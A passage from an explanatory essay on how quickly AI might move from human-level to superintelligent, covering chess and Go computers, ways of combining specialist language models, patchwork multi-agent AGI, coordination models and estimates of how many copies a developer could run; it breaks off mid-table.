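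Smith does not think AI's uneven abilities count against this. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's rabbit is better at telling sounds apart, but nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. Humans also didn't need to beat other animals at every mental task to dominate the planet.

One of Smith's examples shows how much a computer's speed can add. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, and the model proposed experiments and learned from the results. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. According to a commentator Smith quotes, the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might manage 20 to 30 in a good month. Some of that advantage came from the laboratory's robots, which would also have helped a human scientist.

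A reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, asked why scientists still had to work on their projects for months if AI was superintelligent, instead of just telling it to do their jobs. This objection is fair if superintelligence must cover virtually all cognitive tasks. Smith's own account also suggests that AI still lacks something. He bets that it could defeat humanity today if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory (the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero), capable robots, and control of its whole production chain.

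In a later post, Smith wrote that AGI or ASI is "certainly here" but that the world remains much the same. Smith gets a zero or negative gap only by using a lenient definition of superintelligence. This is little help in estimating how long AI will take to go from matching humans to far surpassing them at skills computers didn't already have.

### Can strengths make up for missing skills?

If an AI's strengths can make up for the skills it lacks, it could become superhuman before its weakest skill catches up. Chess has the longest record of engineers trying this. Programs compensated for poor judgment by examining enormous numbers of positions, but for years this left them with weaknesses that strong players could exploit.

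Hsu (1999) describes two such failures in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz was about as strong as David Levy, an International Master. Levy steered the games towards positions that computers played badly, and won 4–0. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue was level with the world champion, Garry Kasparov, after four games. Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two games easily.

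Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the 1997 rematch, the team prioritized adding chess knowledge over adding speed, and made the program adjustable between games. Deep Blue won that match while searching about 200 million positions a second. It didn't need a grandmaster's intuition, but its builders had to fill the worst gaps in its chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit several parts working together, including the search chips, a complex method of evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games.

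How well speed makes up for judgment also depends on the time available. A computer first beat a chess grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes for each player. No computer beat one at regulation speed until 11 years later. The grandmaster Viswanathan Anand once lost to a PC program by 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games, but beat the same program by 1.5 to 0.5 in slow ones. The same AI can therefore be superhuman under a tight deadline but worse than a human expert when both have more time.

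An AI that is far better than humans at a task can still have a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they lost to amateurs. The best of them won by getting KataGo to leave a large ring of its stones open to capture. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

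More computing power did not solve the problem. KataGo still lost 72% of its games against the attack when it searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to surpass the best humans. Training it against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness either. KataGo's strengths were enough to beat opponents who played normally, but not to protect it from one who knew its weakness. A superintelligence might similarly do brilliant science and still lose to a person who had found such a weakness in it.

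Effort can replace insight more easily in mathematics because no opponent looks for weaknesses and a single correct proof is enough. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis with Deep Blue's brute-force search. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", although the proof is valid.

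OpenAI's o3 also relied on effort to solve the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, o3 generated a total of 5.7 billion tokens (pieces of words) in repeated attempts at 100 puzzles, about 5,700 times the length of *War and Peace*.

Human creativity may work partly the same way. Kilov cites research suggesting that each new work by a scientist or artist has a roughly constant chance of being a hit, so those who produce more have more hits. If that also holds for AI, a system with mediocre taste could outdo a brilliant scientist by producing thousands of times as many ideas. But someone would have to pick out the good ones, which takes little time or money for a proof in Lean and much more for a new drug or a business strategy.

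Memory is harder to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for AI's inability to store new memories by giving it a very long context, the text a model can take in at once. An AI can then read an entire codebase each time it starts work. The researchers argue that this is expensive and fails for tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these can make an AI look more general than it is.

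Making up for a weakness also requires knowing where it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI's errors are often local and hard to predict, and that a small change in wording can turn a success into a failure. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. An AI with a high average score can still be hard to rely on, because neither the system nor its user can tell when to switch to another method.

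### Does joining abilities add anything new?

A system that combined specialist abilities would do more than match the best human in every field only if those abilities were more useful together than separately.

Combining specialist abilities might produce superintelligence because some discoveries depend on knowing two distant fields. A reader of Smith's article who had studied number theory gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof relied on an earlier observation by Gerhard Frey, who had connected the theorem to a seemingly unrelated part of mathematics. Such connections are rare because most mathematicians know only a small part of the subject. An AI that knew all of it would have many more chances to notice them.

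The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that more can be done with existing knowledge than experts had done. In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October he said that the problem was still beyond AI, and guessed that humans and AI might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge and Claude had a proof five weeks later. According to Zador, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. That suggests an AI can go well beyond the best humans in a field by using known methods on a scale no human could manage.

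Smith expects similar gains outside mathematics. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the knowledge consists of many small techniques spread across the workforce. Smith suggests that an AI with enough sensors could gather that kind of knowledge and quickly improve on it. He also speculates that some parts of nature follow patterns that AI could use even though they are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. If so, an AI with only human-level judgment could make discoveries that no group of humans could. Both ideas are plausible, but Smith offers them only as possibilities.

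At other tasks there may be little left to gain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because chance decides too much of the outcome. Smith suspects the same may be true of everyday judgment, such as recommending a film or a place for lunch. If they are right, AI could match the best humans at these tasks and then stop improving, however many other abilities its developers added. AI would then never reach superintelligence defined as a wide lead over humans at every task, though it could reach superintelligence defined as a high average across tasks on the same day it reached human level.

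## Can specialist abilities be combined in one model?

Engineers can already combine the abilities of specialist models if the specialists started as copies of the same model. In the best recent results, the combined model kept more than 90% of the specialists' gains from extra training. This supports the capability-merging argument's premise that abilities can be combined with little loss. But combined models do much worse at tasks that need two of the abilities at once.

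Developers have four main ways to combine specialist abilities, and they often use several for the same model. They can let a model call a specialist program as a tool, train one model on many tasks, train specialists and have one model learn from them, or merge the specialists' internal numbers into one model.

### Calling a specialist program as a tool

In tool use, the specialist program stays separate from the language model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model can use a calculator, a search engine or AlphaFold this way without having their abilities itself.

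Models need training to use tools well while they reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes first instructing a model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model managed this only occasionally, but that was enough to begin reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The practice tasks included about 50,000 searches and 25,000 programming problems, with real search engines and coding tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation, describes tests of formal mathematics in which the model supplied the ideas and could make up to 500 calls to the Lean proof checker, which caught errors, and to a search engine for proof steps.

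Tools complicate comparisons between AI and people, because people can use them too. Morris and colleagues proposed a jaggedness index that compares a model without tools to people without tools. They note that tools could substantially change the performance of both, and suggest also measuring whole systems, including their tools. A biologist with AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape as well as a language model with AlphaFold can, so tools give AI a lead mainly because it can call them faster and knows how to use more of them.

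### Training one model on many tasks

In 2022, DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it fell short of specialist systems at many of its tasks. Language models took the idea much further. DeepSeek trained V4 to predict the next token in more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, so one network learned all of these subjects together.

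Abilities start to conflict when developers use reinforcement learning to improve particular skills. All skills depend on the same weights (the numbers in a network that training adjusts), so a change that improves coding can make the model worse at logic. Engineers call this the see-saw effect. Training on all the skills at once can pull the weights in conflicting directions, and training on them one after another can erase skills learned earlier.

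*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this kind of forgetting in a model that learned logic, then mathematics, then coding. During the coding stage, its score on one logic test fell from 43.24 to 30.55. The apparent forgetting on another logic test was less serious, because the model lost points mainly for writing answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

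Developers of large models have the same problem. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes skills getting steadily worse as training moved from one goal to the next. Its developers added a final stage that used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore the lost skills. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that following instructions strictly can conflict with writing answers that people like, and that no order of training is best for every model.

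### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models have a design called "mixture of experts". Each "expert" is a small block of weights inside one layer of the network, so the model is not a team of specialists, despite the name. For every token, a component called a router picks a few blocks and skips the rest, which saves computing power.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 of these blocks and one more that every token uses. The router picks six of the 384 in each layer, so each token uses 366 of about 23,400. In the first three layers, a fixed formula determines the six from the token's identity alone, so the choice can't depend on whether the topic is law or medicine. DeepSeek also trains the router to avoid giving some blocks far more work than others.

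The expert blocks in a mixture-of-experts model are trained together from the start. Some may respond more to code or to French, but none can answer a question alone. This makes it one model trained on many tasks, so its design is not evidence that developers can combine specialist models that have already been trained.

### Distilling specialists into one model

Many developers now train several copies of one model, each in a different field, and then distil these specialists into a single model. They train this model, called the student, to behave like whichever specialist suits the task.

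To build DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained a single model on examples generated by specialist models, each in its own field. The fields were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software engineering and online search. According to the report, the single model performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

A student that learns only from specialists' answers never sees how a specialist would recover from the student's own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek adopted for V4, addresses this:

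1. The student writes its own answer to a problem, for example in mathematics.
2. At each point in that answer, the mathematics specialist calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's.

With several specialists, training tries to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k} w_k \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k\right)$$

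Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's set of probabilities for the next token, $\pi_k$ is specialist $k$'s, and $w_k$ is how much weight the developers give that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into V4. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model distilled from twelve specialists, in fields including coding, search, safety and knowing when not to answer.

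In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods for combining specialists, using the same starting model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. They trained specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. The table shows the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model achieved. At 0%, it is no better than the starting model, and at 100%, it is as good as the specialist.

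| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all three at once | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Copying specialists' written answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic on weights | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
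| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

On-policy distillation did best on average, but the differences between the better methods may not be reliable. The mathematics specialist beat the starting model by only about nine percentage points on two short competitions, so a small change in score moves the percentages a lot. Ma and colleagues were also testing their own method.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned each distillation method separately and found that all reached nearly the same accuracy. Training with on-policy distillation took about 15 to 23 times as much computing time as training the model to copy the specialists' successful answers. The choice of method may therefore matter less than the methods' inventors suggest. For the argument that capabilities can be merged, it matters more that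 several methods work.

### What the combined model loses

Average scores can hide large losses in particular skills. Xiaomi used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the combined model with the best available teacher on each of 12 tests. That teacher was sometimes the student itself before distillation. The combined model beat the best teacher on eight tests and lost on four.

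The student fell furthest short of a specialist on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Its score rose from 42.5 to 45.4, while the search specialist scored 51.7, so it gained only about a third of the specialist's advantage. Distillation also lowered the student's creative writing score from 90.1 to 86.2. No specialist had been better than the original student at creative writing.

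Developers can protect a student model's abilities on tasks that no specialist covers by using a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes. The frozen copy has no effect while the student still behaves as it did before, and pulls the student back toward that behavior when it drifts.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection made a large difference when combining six specialists that had been trained much more than usual after branching from a common model. The main stage of its method recovered 91% of the specialists' average gain with the frozen copy and 61% without it. General reasoning still lagged after that stage. A short second stage nearly fixed this and brought the recovery to 97%, but business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by about a point.

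The 97% is a share of a fairly small gain. The starting model averaged 70.1 across the six fields, the specialists 73.7 and the combined model 73.6. The combined model was better than the specialist in one field, perception, by 1.3 points. Combining specialists this way produces a model about as good as the best of them in each field, with a few small improvements, but not a sudden leap beyond all of them.

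Distillation is fast, though. Liang and colleagues' two stages would have taken 585 hours on a single graphics chip, and took less than a day on the 32 chips they used. A much larger model would need more computing time, but if developers already had a specialist for every skill, distillation alone probably wouldn't add years to the gap.

A bigger obstacle is that all of these specialists are closely related models. Liang and colleagues' method requires every specialist to have the same design and starting model as the student. Ma and colleagues found that a shared origin was critical for stable training. AlphaFold and a Go program have different designs from a language model and don't produce text, so developers can't distil them this way. Engineers can connect two different networks by training a small layer between them, as they have done to let language models use image-recognition networks,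 but each network still does its own part of the job.

### Merging weights

Weight merging combines specialists without further training. Because the specialists started as copies of one base model, engineers can subtract the base weights from each specialist's weights to find what its training changed. Task arithmetic, a method from 2022, adds these changes back to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \left(\theta_k - \theta_0\right)$$

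Here $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights, $\theta_k$ is specialist $k$'s weights, and $c_k$ controls how much of that specialist's change to include. If every $c_k$ is $1/K$, the result is the average of the $K$ specialists' weights.

Suppose that one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in a mathematics specialist and 0.40 in a coding specialist. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is

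$$0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times (-0.10) = 0.55$$

Interference occurs when, for example, mathematics training raises a weight and coding training lowers it, so the merged value suits neither. A skill may depend on many of a large model's billions of weights having the right values together. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) names disruption of these combinations as a main reason merging can improve one field at the expense of another.

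Results from merging specialist models vary widely. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-weight model, the best merge recovered 99% of the specialists' gains. Merging worked less well with smaller models and with specialists whose skills overlapped. Liang and colleagues recovered only 24% to 42%. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports 67% for models that handle both images and text.

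The likely reason is how far the specialists had moved from the base model. Xie and colleagues' specialists had only had reinforcement learning, which tends to leave a model close to where it started. Liang and colleagues' specialists had first had large-scale training on written examples. When Liang and colleagues gradually moved a model's weights from the starting model's towards each specialist's, business understanding improved early. General reasoning and work with tools barely improved, or got worse, until the weights had nearly reached the specialist's. Averaging six specialists leaves the weights well short of that point, and Liang and colleagues' averaged model was worse than the starting model at both general reasoning and work with tools.

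Merging also works only modestly for models that different people trained for their own purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested merges of up to 12 such models with a common base. With all 12 merged, task arithmetic scored about 1.5 points above the best single model in one 8-billion-weight family (Qwen) and 0.6 points below it in another (Llama). Methods that moved the weights much further from the base caused severe forgetting.

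The specialists most worth merging may be the hardest to merge, because a specialist far above human level at something has probably had a great deal of extra training. This is a problem for the capability-merging argument. Distillation works better for such specialists, and Liang and colleagues use a merged model only as the starting point for distillation.

### Attached and integrated skills

A model can have two skills without being able to use them together. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described two extreme ways an AI could have a superhuman skill, using the example of writing very fast programs for graphics chips.

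- An **attached skill** works like a built-in tool. The AI hands the problem to a narrow part of itself and gets an answer back, much as a person uses a calculator. That part can't draw deeply on the AI's other knowledge. Engineers could in principle separate it out for people to use, and they would get most of the benefit.
- An **integrated skill** is part of the AI's general thinking. While learning to write fast programs, the AI also learns strategies that it can apply to a very different field after a little practice. Nobody could separate the skill from the AI's general intelligence.

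Greenblatt thought that the leading models of the time were much closer to having attached skills, especially in the areas where they had received the most training.

The kind of skill required for the capability-merging argument depends on the conclusion. Attached skills are enough for an AI to beat the best human at each task separately. But an AI needs integrated skills to connect distant fields, or to use its strengths to make up for abilities it lacks. Attached skills also give AI a smaller lead over people, who could use the same specialist programs.

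The most direct evidence comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used stronger teacher models to teach an 8-billion-weight model pairs of skills, then tested it on tasks that needed both. When the pair was coding and reading long documents, the student improved on every test of either skill alone. But on questions about long pieces of code, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

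The student made some progress with the other two pairs. After learning coding and tool use, it fixed 8.05% of the real software problems in one test, up from 6.63%, while its teacher fixed 9.84%. After learning mathematics and long documents, it improved on one combined test and got slightly worse on another. Across all three pairs, it scored within about 5% of the teachers on the separate skills but 18% to 24% below the best teacher on combined tasks.

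Some of that shortfall may be due to the student's size, since the largest teacher had four times as many weights. But the skills also seem to have been attached to the model without being combined, because size doesn't easily explain why a model would get better at both skills and no better at using them together.

Other results point towards integration. In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues taught a tiny network two arithmetic operations separately, then tested it on problems that combined them. Distilled versions of the network got 80% to 90% of these problems right without having practised any, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on both operations eventually did better. Xiaomi found that training MiMo-V2-Flash to fix software also improved its mathematics and general reasoning, which would be surprising if coding were a purely attached skill.

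The evidence suggests that current models' skills are partly integrated, but less than the stronger forms of the capability-merging argument require. Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, which may integrate their skills better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether a leading model's mathematical skill helps it with biology or business.

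Developers can avoid the problem by training directly on combined tasks. DeepSeek, for example, has a specialist for software engineering with tools as well as one for programming. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve skills make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. A new scientific problem may also need a combination that nobody thought to include.

Greenblatt expects skills to become more integrated as AI improves, and to be mostly integrated by the time AI can do virtually all human cognitive work. He also thinks AI may still be somewhat worse than people at integration then, but make up for it with greater knowledge and speed. If so, integration could be AI's weakest skill. The gap might then be short, because an AI that reached human level at integration could immediately apply its superhuman knowledge of one field to problems in all the others.

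### Do abilities rise together?

The length of the gap also depends on whether improving one ability tends to improve the rest. One way to find out is to look for a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts most of its test scores:

$$s_{mb} \approx a_b + \lambda_b\, g_m$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on test $b$, $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $a_b$ reflects how easy the test is, and $\lambda_b$ is how strongly scores on the test depend on general ability. If the formula fits well, models that do better on one test usually do better on the others.

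DeepSeek's models roughly fit this pattern. Before any specialist training, V4-Pro scored higher than V3.2 on 21 of 24 tests, but the size of the change varied widely. From V3.2 to V4-Pro, the score rose from 27.1 to 62.6 on one test of factual recall and fell from 63.9 to 59.2 on a programming test.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that one ability helps another. V4-Pro has more than twice as many weights as V3.2, and DeepSeek also improved its training data. These changes could have improved each ability separately.

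The training experiments are more informative because they change one skill and measure the others. Wang and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of mathematics problems, and the models got worse at harder mathematics. Even a model that learned from a stronger one fell slightly below its starting level on the harder tests. Replacing a tenth of its easy training problems with more varied ones improved its results on all five tests, including the hard ones. Narrow training can therefore weaken closely related skills, but adding a little variety can be enough to prevent this.

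Morris and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for jaggedness. They think a model's abilities might become more even with more or different pretraining, the broad early stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers might make those abilities more uneven, because it pushes towards specific goals. They offer this as a possibility to test, but it fits Wang and colleagues' results.

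If they are right, a weak skill that benefits from broad training could catch up while developers work on something else. But a skill that needs its own practice tasks will improve only when somebody builds those tasks, however good the model becomes at mathematics.

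## Can many AI systems together be superhuman when none is alone?

A company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone, and a group of AI systems could likewise do things that none of its members can. If so, developers wouldn't need to fit every skill into one model. They could connect AI systems that are good at different things, which can fill gaps in their abilities. They could also run a huge number of copies of a single system, which adds labour and speed, though every copy has the same weaknesses.

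### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level AI may arrive as a "patchwork", a network of AI agents with complementary skills. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, usually with tools such as a search engine. No agent in the network would match people at everything they routinely do, but the network as a whole would. Most discussions of human-level AI assume that it will arrive as one system from one developer.

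Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A plans the report and asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The network can produce a financial analysis even if none of the agents could do so alone. But the example doesn't show that a patchwork is necessary, because these agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. DeepSeek already trains its models to search and run code while they reason.

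Tomašev and colleagues expect a patchwork mainly because the leading models are too expensive for most tasks. Businesses therefore often choose cheaper agents that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet that demand. This explains why a network of specialists might form, but the network is more capable than the leading model only where a specialist beats that model, as AlphaFold does at predicting protein shapes, or where splitting up a task makes it manageable.

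Eric Drexler published an earlier version of this idea in 2019, in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services working together, each with a limited task, than from a single agent. In that case, no one machine would be the first superintelligence.

This would make the gap hard to measure. A developer can run tests on a single system, but Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of fields. The change could also be sudden, because a better orchestrator (the program that decides which agent does what) might make the same agents far more capable without any new model.

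The network might include people. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, since AI and people together can already do whatever people can. They would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs. By that standard, the gap could start years before AI matched people without human help.

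### Why a team can beat a better individual

*Organizing Intelligence* gives a simple model of how skills combine in a firm. In its main example, a firm needs both coding and writing, and its competence, which determines how much each member produces in a firm of a given size, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

Here $\bar{y}_1$ is the average coding skill and $\bar{y}_2$ the average writing skill. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so being excellent at one skill can't make up for being terrible at the other. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

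The same formula gives results for two kinds of AI, a generalist that scores 4 at both skills and a system that combines the specialists' best skills:

| Who does the work | Coding | Writing | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writers only | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Generalist AI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coders and writers in equal numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI with both specialists' skills | 9 | 9 | 9 |

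In the example, the generalist AI is more than twice as competent as any person but still loses to the human team. Most tests compare AI with individual people, so they can make AI look closer to outperforming human organisations than it is.

The apparent advantage of putting all the skills in one system in the last row (9 versus 5) depends on the formula averaging everyone's skills, as if the writers had to do some of the coding. *Organizing Intelligence* also describes a version in which each member spends its time on the tasks that suit it best. In that version, one coder and one writer produce exactly as much as two systems that each have both skills.

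Combining skills in one system is therefore most valuable for work that can't be divided cleanly. To answer a question about a very long piece of code, for example, the same system has to follow a long document and understand the program. Wang and colleagues found that small models trained in both skills did badly at this. For a job like the financial report, a patchwork of systems might do about as well as a single system with all the skills.

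In this model, adding copies of an AI doesn't raise competence. A thousand copies of an AI that scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing still average 9 and 1, so their competence is still 1.8. Genewein and colleagues write that human groups seem to benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. They consider it an open question how far copies of one language model could benefit from specialising, perhaps by starting with different instructions.

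### How coordination limits a team's size

A team also has to coordinate. Dividing the work makes everyone more productive at first, but a larger team has more meetings, more misunderstandings and more people pursuing their own goals. *Organizing Intelligence* gives each person and AI a coordination score, $c$, as well as scores for coding and writing. In a firm of $m$ members with an average coordination score of $\bar{c}$, the output per member is

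$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{\bar{c}-1}$$

The middle term is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly in small teams and then levels off. The last term is the net effect of having more colleagues. If $\bar{c}$ is below 1, it shrinks as the firm grows, so output per member peaks at a certain size:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-\bar{c}} - 1$$

The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best team size is 6. It would be about 16 at a score of 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. This formula doesn't include competence, so more competent members make a team more productive without increasing its best size.

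This matters for AI because developers can copy it. A million copies with a coordination score of 0.75 would produce only about a fifteenth as much in a single organisation as in separate teams of six. They would still get an enormous amount done, but as many small teams rather than as one superhuman organisation.

Tests of individual skills can miss the value of good coordination. The example also includes two human coordinators, who score 0.97 at coordination but only 1 at both coding and writing, the tasks a test would measure. They are the worst people in the firm at both tasks, yet adding them to the twelve specialists raises total output from 165 to 182.

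Above a coordination score of 1, there is no best size. Each new member makes the others more productive, so output per member keeps rising as the organisation grows. This threshold separates four kinds of AI in the model:

| Kind of AI | Skill at tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person working alone, but not above the best human at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 |
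| Supercompetent AI | Above every human at every task | 1 or below |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human at every task | Above 1 |
| ASI | Above every human at every task | Above every human, and above 1 |

An AI that beat the best expert in every field would meet Patel's definition of superintelligence, but here it would only be supercompetent unless it could also work in very large groups. Supercooperative AI, by contrast, would consist of systems that are individually unremarkable at some or all tasks, but enough of them together could outproduce any human organisation.

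In the model, superintelligence could also arrive abruptly. If an AI were already supercompetent, raising its coordination score from 0.99 to 1.01 would take its best team size from 174 to infinity, and this improvement might be too small to show up in any benchmark. But the threshold comes from the formula, which its inventors call "a little 'ad hoc'", and the scores are made up. A real group of AIs would also run out of computers or useful work before it became infinitely productive.

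There are good reasons to think AI systems could coordinate better than people. *Organizing Intelligence* attributes the limits on human organisations to finite attention, knowledge that is hard to put into words, and employees' concern for their own careers. Copies of one AI could give each other an entire codebase or chain of calculations without summarising it, and developers could give them all the same objective. Experiments are needed to find out whether these advantages are enough to make a group of AI systems superhuman when none is alone.

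### How many copies could a developer run?

A developer that has just trained a human-level AI will already own or rent enough computers to run a large number of copies. Training a language model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Generating one token takes about $2N$ operations. If the training computers generated text instead, the number of tokens they could produce in the time that training took would be about

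$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its developer needed more computers to train it.

Suppose training used 15 trillion tokens and took 90 days. The same computers could then generate 45 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy wrote 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, the developer could run about 580,000 copies at once.

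Genewein and colleagues' lowest bar for superintelligence is to beat 10,000 experts who work for ten years. If those experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours in total. The copies, working day and night, would work that many hours in about two weeks.

The estimate of 580,000 could be much too high. Chips usually do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, because they spend more of their time moving data. Each copy also needs its own chip memory for the text it is working on, and long tasks need a lot of it. If these problems reduced output tenfold, the developer could run only 58,000 copies.

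The first human-level AI might also need far more computing power per task than the estimate allows. If it needed 1,024 attempts at each task, the number o3 made at each visual puzzle, 580,000 copies would do the work of fewer than 600 people. The developer would also want some of its computers to serve customers and train the next model.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It counts only the broad first stage of training, but Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, often made up of practice tasks, have started to use as much computing power or more. A developer that needed twice as many computers for training could run twice as many copies afterwards. Running costs also tend to fall. If they fell by three-quarters each year, as in Genewein and colleagues' estimate, the same spending would support over 9 million copies two years later.

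A person working alongside 580,000 others couldn't read all their emails, let alone learn from all their experience. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that increase with computing power, and most of them would help a large group work together:

| Advantage | How it could help a group |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | An AI manager could talk to every member directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management |
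| Speed of internal processing | Members could think faster, or explore more ideas in parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | Members could keep far more of a project in mind than a person can |
| Independence from particular hardware | Members could move to better computers, perhaps without stopping work |
| Perfect copying | Developers could train one specialist, copy it as often as the work required and pause the copies afterwards |
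| Sharing of experience | Members could replay records of each other's work, and identical copies could pool updates to their weights |

Some of these advantages conflict. Identical copies can most easily pool what they learn, but they share the same weaknesses. If developers train copies to specialise, the group gains a wider range of skills, but an update that improves the copy specialised in mathematics may make the one specialised in programming worse. Even perfect records have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that watching somebody else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good ones.

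### How well do AI agents work together?

Early studies of AI teams found serious problems. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of language models failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work and failed to check results properly. But these failure rates don't show that a single agent would have done better, because the tasks might have been hard.

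In another 2025 study that *Organizing Intelligence* cites, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents made some results worse. Extra agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Uncoordinated groups amplified early mistakes by up to 17.2 times. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so these percentages may not hold for the best agents of late 2026. The difficulty with sequential work will probably last longer, because a second agent can't start a step that depends on the first agent's unfinished work.

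Later results are better, at least for software. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had to rebuild complex programs. The model and the software that ran it stayed the same, and only the number of agents changed. Going from one agent to 128 raised the average score on five programs by 9.47 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 49%.

For one of the programs, pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the experiment went up to 1,024 agents. All the groups had six hours:

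| Agents | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
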